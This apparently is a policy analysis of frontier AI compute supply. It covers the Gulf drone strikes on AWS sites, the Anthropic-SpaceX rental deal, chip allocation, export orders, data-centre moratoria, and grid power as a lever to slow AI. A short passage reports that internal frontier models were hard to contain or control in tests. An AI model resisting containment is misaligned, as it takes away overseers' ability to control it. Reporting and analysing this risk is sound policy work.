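The standard has made the most visible progress. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. It found many of the rules useful but concluded that they were not designed for such sites. Security at ordinary data centres concentrates on traffic entering and leaving the building, whereas a training cluster moves enormous amounts of data between its own chips, often with no point at which a security system could inspect it. Responding to an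 intrusion is also more expensive, because stopping a cluster to investigate wastes computing time. Without a suitable standard, AI developers either treat their sites like ordinary data centres or improvise their own rules. The foundation favours adapting existing standards over writing new ones.

NIST published a first draft of its own analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July 2026. It starts from earlier NIST work on scientific supercomputers and looks for threats that are new or more serious in AI data centres. It covers the computing environment, meaning access, management, calculation and data storage, but leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a related project. Public comments closed on 25 September.

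The draft is meant to lay the groundwork for security guidelines, so builders can't yet follow it as a standard. It also leaves out the parts of a site that are hardest to change after construction. An owner who starts building now must guess what later rules will require of the walls, power systems and entrances.

### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Physical attack on data centres became a practical problem in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services sites soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones hit two sites in the UAE directly and that a strike close to the third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure. Fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. The attacks interrupted banking and payment services, as Kahn (2026) reported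 in *Fortune*.

The disruption lasted far longer than an ordinary outage. At the end of April, Amazon expected restoration in the UAE to take several more months, and AWS still listed 37 services there as disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data and resources held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company was still replacing damaged infrastructure and trying to recover resources in the other affected zones. AWS gave no completion date and promised only an update "in the coming months".

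AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres kept separate so that one failure doesn't stop the others. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what this arrangement could withstand. Backups in other regions worked better, and most customers resumed operations elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

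These customers recovered by moving their workloads elsewhere. A frontier developer could keep copies of its weights in several countries and do the same, but it would need spare chips. Losing a gigawatt site would remove more than 300,000 advanced chips, and few companies have that many idle. The developer would probably have to ration its customers' use or stop some research. The AWS strikes are only indirect evidence of how a frontier developer would fare, because the reported outages mainly affected ordinary cloud services.

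The strikes also affected the UAE's plan to build a 5 GW AI campus on a single site of about 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, describes a likely change to a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might keep the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE with OpenAI as a partner, was expected to continue with some extra protection. Its first 200 MW were due in 2026. Iran had threatened that site in a video in April.

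G42, the Emirati company in charge, replied that work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs or completion dates. Several smaller sites would limit the damage from one attack, but each would need its own power connection, guards and cooling. A dispersed network may suit inference better than a training run that needs very fast links between its chips.

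### What war risk costs the owner

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war might change the value of their hypothetical 100 MW site in the UAE. Their base case leaves the war out, so they also consider a short war and a long one.

| Assumption or result | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the project | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction and other non-IT costs | 10% | 20% |
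| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with the US site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the long-war case, the UAE falls from first to sixth place among the ten countries. Its site goes from being worth 3.5% more than the American site in the base case to 7.8% less, a drop equal to 11.3% of the American site's value, or more than $1.1 billion.

We can roughly break that loss down into higher non-IT costs, insurance and delay. At Epoch AI's prices, a site with 100 MW of servers costs $4.4 billion, including $1.4 billion for everything except IT equipment. A 20% rise in the non-IT part adds $280 million. Insurance at 1% of the site's cost adds $44 million a year, or about $370 million over 12 years at a discount rate of 6%. A year's delay costs an American site $543 million. Together these make about $1.2 billion, close to the model's result. Delay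 is the largest item but accounts for less than half of the total. The same calculation for the short war gives about $670 million, against roughly $520 million in the model, so the breakdown is only approximate.

The insurance assumption could be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. If an owner paid that rate on the whole $4.4 billion for 12 years, the premiums would have a present value of about $1.8 billion, or 18% of the site's value. Wartime prices may not last 12 years, and an owner might insure only part of the site. But insurers had also reduced how much cover they offered, so some owners may be unable to insure everything at any price.

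Even full insurance protects a data centre's owner better than its customers, because the owner is paid after an attack while customers still have to wait for new chips and a repaired building. Neither scenario includes an estimate of what customers would lose if a site were out of service for six months or more.

### Which models and work can go abroad

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) starts from the Gulf strikes and sets out questions for nine months of research about which assets and types of work could go to which countries, and on what conditions. It doesn't conclude that all frontier computing should stay in the United States, and it doesn't yet assign any work to particular countries. Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds and rents out data centres, supports the project.

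The paper covers risks from host governments as well as theft, sabotage and physical attack. A host government may have legal powers to demand data or change how a site operates, and even close allies' laws don't always match American interests. A host could also use its control of the site as leverage in a dispute, since moving a large cluster elsewhere would be slow and expensive. Brookings regards this leverage as a risk for the United States, but Leicht wants American allies to gain it through access deals, as protection for themselves.

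Physical attack differs from these political risks because the host can't remove the threat by signing a contract. Brookings doubts that even costly defences would reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones or protect a site's power supply. The paper also compares the danger of depending on training clusters abroad with that of the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. If too many clusters ended up in one foreign region, the United States might have to promise to defend them.

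The type of work a data centre does also matters. Brookings considers sites that develop frontier models especially sensitive, whether they train the models or run inference for research. The case for building abroad is stronger for sites that serve customers, because nearby sites can respond faster, though this matters little for long answers. But any site that serves a frontier model has to hold its weights. Keeping training at home therefore protects the training run from sabotage abroad, but it doesn't stop a thief from taking the finished model from a foreign inference site. A developer could limit this risk by serving older models there, but those countries would then have less access to frontier models.

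Critics of strict security worry that it would concentrate supply in a few countries. The United States held almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If the strongest models could run only at sites with vetted staff, specialised hardware and help from powerful intelligence agencies, few other governments could provide such a site soon. The US government would own Nevo's full-scale sites. Users elsewhere might still reach the models online, but they would depend more on American decisions about access.

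Supporters of security reply that protecting foreign sites makes hosting there possible. IAPS expects companies to build many data centres outside the West because of limits on energy and permits at home. With a common standard, governments could make secure construction a condition of exporting chips, and a host could show that it had complied. The US government already attaches political terms to such exports. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites in return for access to Nvidia's chips.

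The reply is persuasive about stable allies that mainly lack a recognised way to prove their sites are secure. It depends on a standard that other countries can afford to meet and inspectors can check, and the NIST draft doesn't yet provide one. The reply is less persuasive about the Gulf, where a site could meet every rule against theft and still be within range of Iranian drones.

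## The case that company decisions set supply before policy can

While governments and builders work on new sites, AI developers decide how much each customer may use, what to charge, who gets a new model first, how many chips to use for research and whose spare chips to rent. Some of these decisions change users' access the same day. A government that wants more frontier AI this year would therefore do better to look at contracts, usage limits and model releases than at building permits. Leicht's warning about scarce access supports this, because a developer without enough chips has to choose whom to serve.

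### How quickly each decision takes effect

| Decision | Recent example | Time until users notice |
|---|---|---|
| Change usage limits | Anthropic doubled one of its limits in May 2026 | The same day |
| Withdraw a model | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Hours or days |
| Change prices | Anthropic shifted towards charging by use | As soon as customers' contracts allow |
| Move chips from research to customers | No dated public example | Probably days or weeks |
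| Rent chips that are already running | Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 | About a month |
| Give up rented chips | Either side can end the SpaceX agreements after an initial period | 90 days |
| Reserve capacity that is nearly ready | Amazon promised Anthropic nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 | About eight months |
| Reserve capacity for later years | Anthropic has contracts that start between 2028 and 2031 | Two to five years |

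The times for changing prices and moving chips are rough guesses, because developers rarely publish them.

Usage limits and prices ration computing capacity. They add no chips, but they can change how much work the same chips do. Suppose a developer can handle 100 units of work by day and 100 by night, while customers want 130 by day and 50 by night. Without rationing by time, the developer serves 150 units and turns 30 away. If tighter limits at peak hours lead customers to move those 30 units to the night, it serves all 180, or 20% more with the same chips.

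Subscribers who pay a flat fee have little reason to economise. Charging them per unit of use instead may lead them to drop less valuable tasks, which frees capacity for other people but favours those who can pay.

When a company raises a usage limit, total use grows by a smaller percentage than the limit does. If the customers who reach their limit account for 40% of all use, doubling that limit raises total use by at most 40%, and by less if some of them don't need the full new allowance.

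### The agreement between Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference on 6 May 2026 that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. The headline of *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) overstates this, but the article makes clear that the figure is an annual rate. Growing 80-fold in a year means roughly tripling every quarter, while growing tenfold means multiplying by about 1.8 every quarter. After one quarter, demand would have been nearly 70% higher than Anthropic had planned for.

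Anthropic rationed its customers' use. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* describes aggressive caps on use and a shift to usage-based pricing. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about the limits and the quality of the results. A shortage of chips doesn't explain all of those complaints, since Anthropic later admitted that three software bugs had affected the tool from early March.

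On the day of the conference, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data centre in Memphis. According to *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the deal would provide more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". Effective immediately, Anthropic doubled how much customers on its main paid plans could use Claude Code in any five hours, stopped lowering the limits at peak hours for individual subscribers, and raised the limits for companies that connect their own software to Claude Opus, one of its most capable models.

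The limits rose before most of the chips could have arrived. Techopedia quotes Anthropic's Tom Brown as expecting to expand its use of Colossus to serve Claude "in the next few days". Because Anthropic knew more chips were coming within weeks, it could presumably run its existing ones with less in reserve. It also credited its other recent deals for the increase, so the SpaceX chips may not account for all of it.

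Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June, but bases that date on the promise. Payments are better evidence of delivery. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the two companies' filings, found that the June terms set a fee of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, with a lower fee while capacity grew in May and June. In the third quarter, SpaceX earned $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month, from an unnamed "Customer B". Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). If that is right, Anthropic was paying about a third more than the full June fee, which would make little sense unless SpaceX had delivered most of the promised chips, plus some extra.

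The two companies enlarged the agreement several times between May and October. In May, the expected cost was nearly $45 billion over three years (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on terms that run into 2029. The monthly fee will be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the computing capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. At June's average price of about $3,850 per chip per month, that fee would rent about 800,000 chips. The actual number is probably lower, since newer chips cost more.

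This kind of capacity can arrive within a month, but either side can still give 90 days' notice to leave once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. The first agreement could therefore end in early April and the second at the end of May. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as warning that "we might need it back at some point" if computing became very scarce. He also reserved the right to reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) considers this condition a new supply risk because Musk would presumably judge what counts as harm.

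### How much of the capacity was new

The chips at Colossus 1, which Anthropic called "new capacity", had been in place for months when Anthropic rented them, so this part of the deal reallocated existing supply. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to April 2024 and estimates that the site reached 340 MW of IT power in July 2025. Its power fell for a few months while the owner changed the cooling system, and it was back to 340 MW by November.

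The June agreement covered about 325,000 chips, and Colossus 1 held over 220,000 of them. The other 100,000 or so would have been at Colossus 2. Some of those may have been newly installed, since that site was growing quickly. The later enlargements of the agreement probably included more new chips, because Anthropic was already renting all of Colossus 1. SpaceX could also have moved chips at Colossus 2 from its own AI model, Grok, to Anthropic. The filings don't give enough detail to distinguish new chips from ones moved from Grok.

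Reallocation can raise frontier AI supply substantially if the previous user gained little from the chips. Axios cites an analyst who believed that Grok's user base never grew large enough to need all of Colossus 1. It also repeats a report by The Information that SpaceX's AI business was using only 11% of its chips' potential. Even a busy cluster performs well below its theoretical maximum, so this figure doesn't mean that 89% of the chips were idle. Axios notes that the cause could have been weak demand or inefficient use.

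The Next Web, drawing on Bloomberg, gives a different explanation. SpaceX had wanted to train Grok on Colossus 1 together with two campuses more than ten miles away, but the links between them were too slow. The site also mixed several generations of chips, and in a training run the faster chips must wait for the slower ones. Musk says training had already moved to Colossus 2. All three explanations suggest that SpaceX gave up little by renting out the site.

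Anthropic could make better use of the site because it wanted the chips for inference. According to Tom's Hardware, answering customers' questions doesn't need the tight coordination between chips that training does. A server with older chips can answer one customer while a newer one answers another. xAI announced that Anthropic would use the site to improve service for its Pro and Max subscribers. A site that was poor for training therefore became useful public supply without any new chips.

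This kind of gain depends on finding a rival that has chips it can't use well. Axios points out that Musk would hardly have rented out his chips if Grok had been in as much demand as Claude. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google for about $920 million a month. Google designs its own AI chips and builds its own data centres, but it was willing to pay a competitor to get capacity sooner.

### How developers divide their chips

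A developer can also free up capacity by reassigning chips it already has. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports from the October 2026 filing that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of that year. Most of it went to research and development, and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers.

Customers were running into their usage limits in these same months, so the shortage was partly Anthropic's choice. The quarterly figures in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) add up to about $16 billion in revenue for the half-year, while serving customers took less than $3 billion of computing. Anthropic could probably have earned more immediately by moving chips from research to serving customers, but it evidently valued the research more.

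OpenAI's split was more even, with roughly half for research and half for customers in 2025. The starting split affects how much a developer can achieve by moving part of its fleet from research to customers. The table shows the effect for a 30/70 split, close to Anthropic's, and for an equal one, assuming that every chip is equally good at both kinds of work.

| Share of all chips moved | 30% serve customers at first | 50% serve customers at first |
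|---|---|---|
| 5% | Customers +17%, research −7% | Customers +10%, research −10% |
| 10% | Customers +33%, research −14% | Customers +20%, research −20% |
| 20% | Customers +67%, research −29% | Customers +40%, research −40% |
| All research chips | Customers +233%, research −100% | Customers +100%, research −100% |

A developer with a million chips can give customers another 100,000 by moving 10% of its chips to customer use. Two buildings at Stargate Abilene hold that many, and the first of them took 16 months from land clearing.

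Moving work between suppliers can be complicated. Anthropic's models run on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which need different software. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a system that decides which work runs on which chips across Anthropic's cloud suppliers. The company spent years building it. A developer without such a system would need longer to move work between suppliers, even if it had the chips.

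A developer may also find it hard to give up research chips for long, even if it postpones only its experiments. Epoch AI argues that frontier companies must spend heavily on experiments to learn which of many plausible research directions work at scale, while companies further behind can copy what the leaders have learned and avoid much of that cost. A leader that moves most of its research chips to serving customers risks losing its lead, and may miss algorithmic improvements that would let each chip serve more people.

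### How governments restrict supply quickly

Governments can restrict supply as fast as companies can change it. In June 2026 an executive order set up a "voluntary framework" that could give the US government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The suspension lasted until 1 July.

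For those 19 days, the supply of Anthropic's two strongest models was zero, even though frontier compute hadn't changed. Anthropic still had its chips and could use them for older models or research, but that didn't help a customer who needed Fable 5.

OpenAI also limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these interventions amount to licensing in practice. The delay this system will cause is hard to judge. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not disclose how the testing framework operates.

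A staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users first, affects everyone else the same way a withdrawal does. The delay may still be worthwhile, because early users can find dangerous flaws or repair their own systems before attackers get the model, as Anthropic intended when it limited access to Mythos in April. The loss to the users who have to wait depends mostly on how long the first stage lasts.

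So the claim that companies act before policy can is true only of policies that add capacity, not of those that remove it. A government can still raise supply quickly in one case, when its own rules are holding back a model. Lifting the June order restored two frontier models without a new chip or power line. Shortening the review of a model that turns out to be safe would work the same way.

### Models that stay inside the company

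A developer may also decide not to release a model. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

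OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither had announced a policy of keeping its best models to itself, so for now such a limit on supply is only a possibility.

If a developer kept its best model for internal use, more chips would do little to give the public access to it. The developer could use a new campus to serve the older model to more people or to run the internal one. The limit on supply would be the developer's willingness to release the better model. The public might not know how large the gap between the two models was, because the developer could improve the internal model several times while the public version stayed the same.

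An internal model also needs chips. If it helps with research, the developer has a reason to give it some of the capacity that now serves customers. The share of Anthropic's capacity that serves customers, which is less than a third, could then fall even as the company's total capacity grew.

### How far reallocation can go

Moving chips from research to serving customers can't keep up with fast growth for long, because a developer eventually runs out of research chips to move. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If use grew at the same pace, a one-third increase in serving capacity would last about ten weeks. If the company stopped all research and used every chip to serve customers, the gain would last a little over nine months, or just over three months at the first quarter's growth rate. These estimates leave out new chips and efficiency gains,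 which extend the time.

The industry faces a similar ceiling. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing to grow faster than the world total during 2026. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the growth in spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. World computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. If it kept growing at that rate, and the five best-resourced developers started 2026 with half of it, the upper end of Epoch's estimate, fourfold annual growth in their computing would lead them to use all of it within about 19 months, by the middle of 2027. With threefold growth, it would take nearly five years.

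These dates are only illustrative, because spending is an imperfect measure of computing power and the five won't all grow at Anthropic's rate. The ceiling is also lower than 100%, because other companies need some of the chips for their own products and won't rent them out at any likely price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Owners with spare chips should therefore become harder to find.

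Getting computing quickly is also expensive. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic received $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts in the third quarter, about half of its total bill of $9.9 billion. It told investors that this cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under its long-term contracts. Computing took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed the loss mainly on the short-term computing and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. A company with less revenue or less patient investors couldn't have afforded to relieve a shortage this way.

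Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing. One reason is that its main cloud suppliers are also its competitors, and Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that they might put their own needs first. By 30 June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of its power contracts run for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases.

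EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's total commitments had reached $895.4 billion by November. Anthropic chose to sign them, but much of the capacity depends on people outside the company. About $213.8 billion is in contracts that one side can end or that depend on conditions such as financing, a building or official approval. Almost all of that money falls due after September 2027. Nearly $35 billion of it, promised to the cloud company Lambda, will lapse if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its site.

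The quick deal in May relied on the same dependence. Anthropic could rent Colossus 1 within weeks because SpaceX's AI business had started work on the site two years earlier and had already found a building, chips and electricity for it. Colossus 1 was also unusually quick to build. About 100,000 chips were in place some four months after work began, and using an old factory saved the time needed to put up a new building.

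Company decisions therefore explain most of what changes for users within weeks or months, leaving energy and building policy little chance to relieve a shortage that has already begun. Over two years or more, those policies help determine how many running chips are available to rent. If nobody had been able to get power for a large site in Memphis in 2024, Anthropic would have had to keep tighter limits on its customers in 2026 or take chips from its own researchers.

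## The case for limiting or conditioning the buildout

Some people would have preferred that a site like the one in Memphis be denied power, or get it only after its owner met stricter conditions. Residents, consumer advocates and environmental groups object to local effects such as higher electricity bills, water use, noise and air pollution. Others worry about the models themselves, and want governments to be able to slow frontier AI if it becomes too dangerous. The two groups sometimes support the same legislation, but different things would satisfy them. A quiet site that ran on clean power, and whose owner paid for its grid connection, would meet most residents' demands but could still be used to train a dangerous model.

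### The residents' case

A nearby data centre doesn't give a town better AI service, because distance from users hardly matters. But residents live with its noise and exhaust, and they share its grid. Fortune (2026) cites studies estimating that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. If wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill, the bill would rise by about 3% to 15%. Fortune also cites projections that AI infrastructure will cause $25 billion a year in health and environmental costs.

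Tax revenue could compensate the places that host data centres, but some states have given it up. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion, according to research cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). In a June 2026 poll reported by Fortune, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their homes.

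Supporters of a pause add that a data centre may stand for decades, while officials could write rules on water, noise and grid costs in a year or so. Once a town has approved a site, it has less power to impose them. The research project Data Center Watch (2026), which tracks opposition to these sites, found in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that local and state governments from Alaska to Florida were restricting data centres before anyone had proposed one there, to give themselves time to write such rules.

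Supporters of the buildout reply that a government can charge for grid upgrades or set noise limits without banning construction, and that a pause delays good projects as well as bad ones. Their argument is good where such rules already exist. Where they don't, a pause with an end date is easier to defend than an open-ended one.

### Which restrictions took effect

State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and moratorium proposals appeared in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Most of the limits that took effect were local. The table shows the main measures and their status as of early December 2026.

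| Measure | Main provision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maine bill | 18-month pause on new sites above 20 MW | Vetoed in April 2026 |
| New York Executive Order 62 | Pause on state environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more | In effect since 14 July 2026 |
| Texas directive | No approvals of new data-centre grid connections until an audit | Issued 3 August; projects still stalled in October |
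| Ohio charter amendments | Bans or strict limits in ten cities and villages | All ten passed in November |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | National halt to new construction until Congress regulates AI | Proposed |

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed the bill because legislators wouldn't exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). The state still ended its tax incentives for data centres.

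New York's order was the first statewide moratorium, but its scope is narrow. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that it covers only certain permits from one state agency, and only applications that the agency had not yet declared complete. Local governments can still issue permits. The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on energy, water, air and noise. Governor Kathy Hochul expects that to take about a year, but Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline.

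The Texas halt began a month before the September moratorium that Stratechery describes. Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and grid operator to audit every data centre that developers planned to connect to the grid (Cobler (2026), *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). About 300 large projects faced possible delays, though many others fell outside the order (KERA News (2026), *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). Industry leaders praised the audit, but policy watchers doubted it would curb growth much (Cobler (2026), *Data center audit lacks specifics*).

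In November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). Ruddock counts 13 states and reports that several of the Ohio amendments won around 70% of the vote. Some measures rejected a particular project, while others banned sites not yet proposed, so the lost megawatts can't be calculated directly from the votes. The elections for state office may matter more. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses, and Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996.

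A national moratorium gained support quickly but remains unlikely to become law soon. In early July the House energy committee wasn't considering one (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). By the end of that month its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, was threatening one unless the industry accepted guardrails (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Two weeks after the election, leading House Democrats called for a national halt (News From The States, 2026, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*). The committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, was still firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, 2026, *Daily on Energy*). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a moratorium would still need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

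### How much capacity opposition has stopped

Three organisations count the projects that local opposition has stopped or slowed, and they measure different things.

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | At least 25 | Less than $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Jan–Mar 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
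| Data Center Watch | Apr–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–Sept 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Jan–Sept 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion |

Relae, a climate company, counted seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects in 2026 and ended four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the total for the same three months at about $130 billion, twice Relae's figure. Heatmap considers even its own figures too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

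Power figures are harder to find than dollar figures. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reports Heatmap Pro's figure of at least 4.7 GW of electricity demand for the projects cancelled in 2025. The 2026 total has to be estimated from the announced investment. At Epoch AI's typical price of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $260 billion would pay for about 5.9 GW of servers, or 8 to 9.5 GW once cooling and other overheads are included. If the 2026 projects had the same ratio of power to investment as those of 2025, the total would be at least 9.4 GW. It could be higher still if some of the announced sums leave out the chips.

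That is nearly half the 20.4 GW that the 99 large sites in Epoch AI's database could draw at the end of November. But those sites exist, whereas many of the cancelled ones might never have been built, since so many requests are speculative. Projects also face obstacles other than opposition. In February 2026, before either state's pause, up to 11 GW of the world's capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, according to a Sightline Climate report described in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The article attributes the delays to power constraints and equipment shortages as well.

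The state pauses are even harder to express as an amount of power. Nearly 12 GW of large projects were waiting for a New York grid connection in May, but Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted investment at $10 billion. At a cost per megawatt that includes chips, that would pay for less than 400 MW of facility power. Most of the queue was evidently too speculative, or too far from needing a permit, to be counted in the $10 billion. There is no reliable figure for Texas.

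### Making data centres pay for the grid

Cost-allocation rules determine who pays for the lines, substations and power plants that a new customer needs. Suppose a utility spends $500 million to connect a 500 MW data centre. If it spreads the cost over a million other customers, they pay $500 each. If the data centre never opens, or closes after a few years, they still pay for equipment that nobody uses. Charging the owner in advance removes that risk. The site would cost roughly $14 billion to $16 billion including its chips, so the charge would add only 3% or 4%.

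States are adopting such rules. South Dakota's governor signed two laws in March 2026 that make large data centres cover infrastructure costs, according to Data Center Watch. New York's order directs regulators to consider advance payments and an insurance pool, but doesn't yet require either. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* describes special tariffs for large loads spreading from state to state, and federal regulators have told grid operators to prevent data centres' costs from shifting to other customers.

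Owners should prefer these conditions to a pause, because in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a year's delay costs an American site more than losing its state tax incentives. Charges also reduce the number of projects in the queue, so a rule that protects residents can speed up construction.

Connection charges don't fully protect other customers from higher bills, however. When demand grows faster than generating capacity, everyone on the grid pays more for electricity, even if data centres have paid the full cost of their connections. New York is considering requiring data centres to support new clean generation, which would address the shortage more directly, but new plants take years to build.

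### Electricity as a means of slowing AI

People who worry about AI catastrophes see the same permits and power contracts as a way to limit the buildout or attach conditions to it. A developer can copy a model or move its software in hours, and a smuggler can hide chips, but a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide or move. Its owner also usually needs permission to connect it to the grid, so governments have several chances to intervene.

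When the owner of a data centre applies for a grid connection, the government could require it to disclose who will use the chips and whether they will train or serve frontier models. Officials would mainly gain information about how the large sites are used, since satellite images already show where they are. Grid operators can't judge whether a model is safe, so a separate AI authority would check the disclosures. If the owner refused to provide them, the utility could offer less power, a later connection or only non-firm service. Once the site was running, the owner would have to report large additions of chips or changes in use. In an emergency, officials could order the utility to cut the site's power.

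Governments and utilities already do some of this for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency miners, who must declare that purpose when they ask for a connection. It can cut their supply to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Kazakhstan's state electricity company has cut off miners when the grid was short of power. Both cases show that a utility can treat one kind of computing differently from another.

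Supporters see cutting off a data centre's electricity as one layer of protection among several, but concede that it has large gaps. Electricity can come from almost anywhere, unlike advanced chips, which only a few companies make. On-site generation is less regulated than a grid connection, and Colossus 2 already uses turbines across a state line. Nearly every large site also has backup generators, so an order to the utility alone might not shut it down. A developer could split its work between several sites or move it abroad. A shutoff could also hit a hospital or bank that used the same building, and a government might abuse its authority to order one.

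These gaps matter more for an emergency shutdown than for disclosure. A developer with its own turbines could ignore a threat to cut its grid supply, but it would still need permits for the turbines, and those permits could carry the same reporting duties. A shutdown, however, works only if officials can also stop the generators, which requires planning before the emergency.

### Limits on building and limits on training

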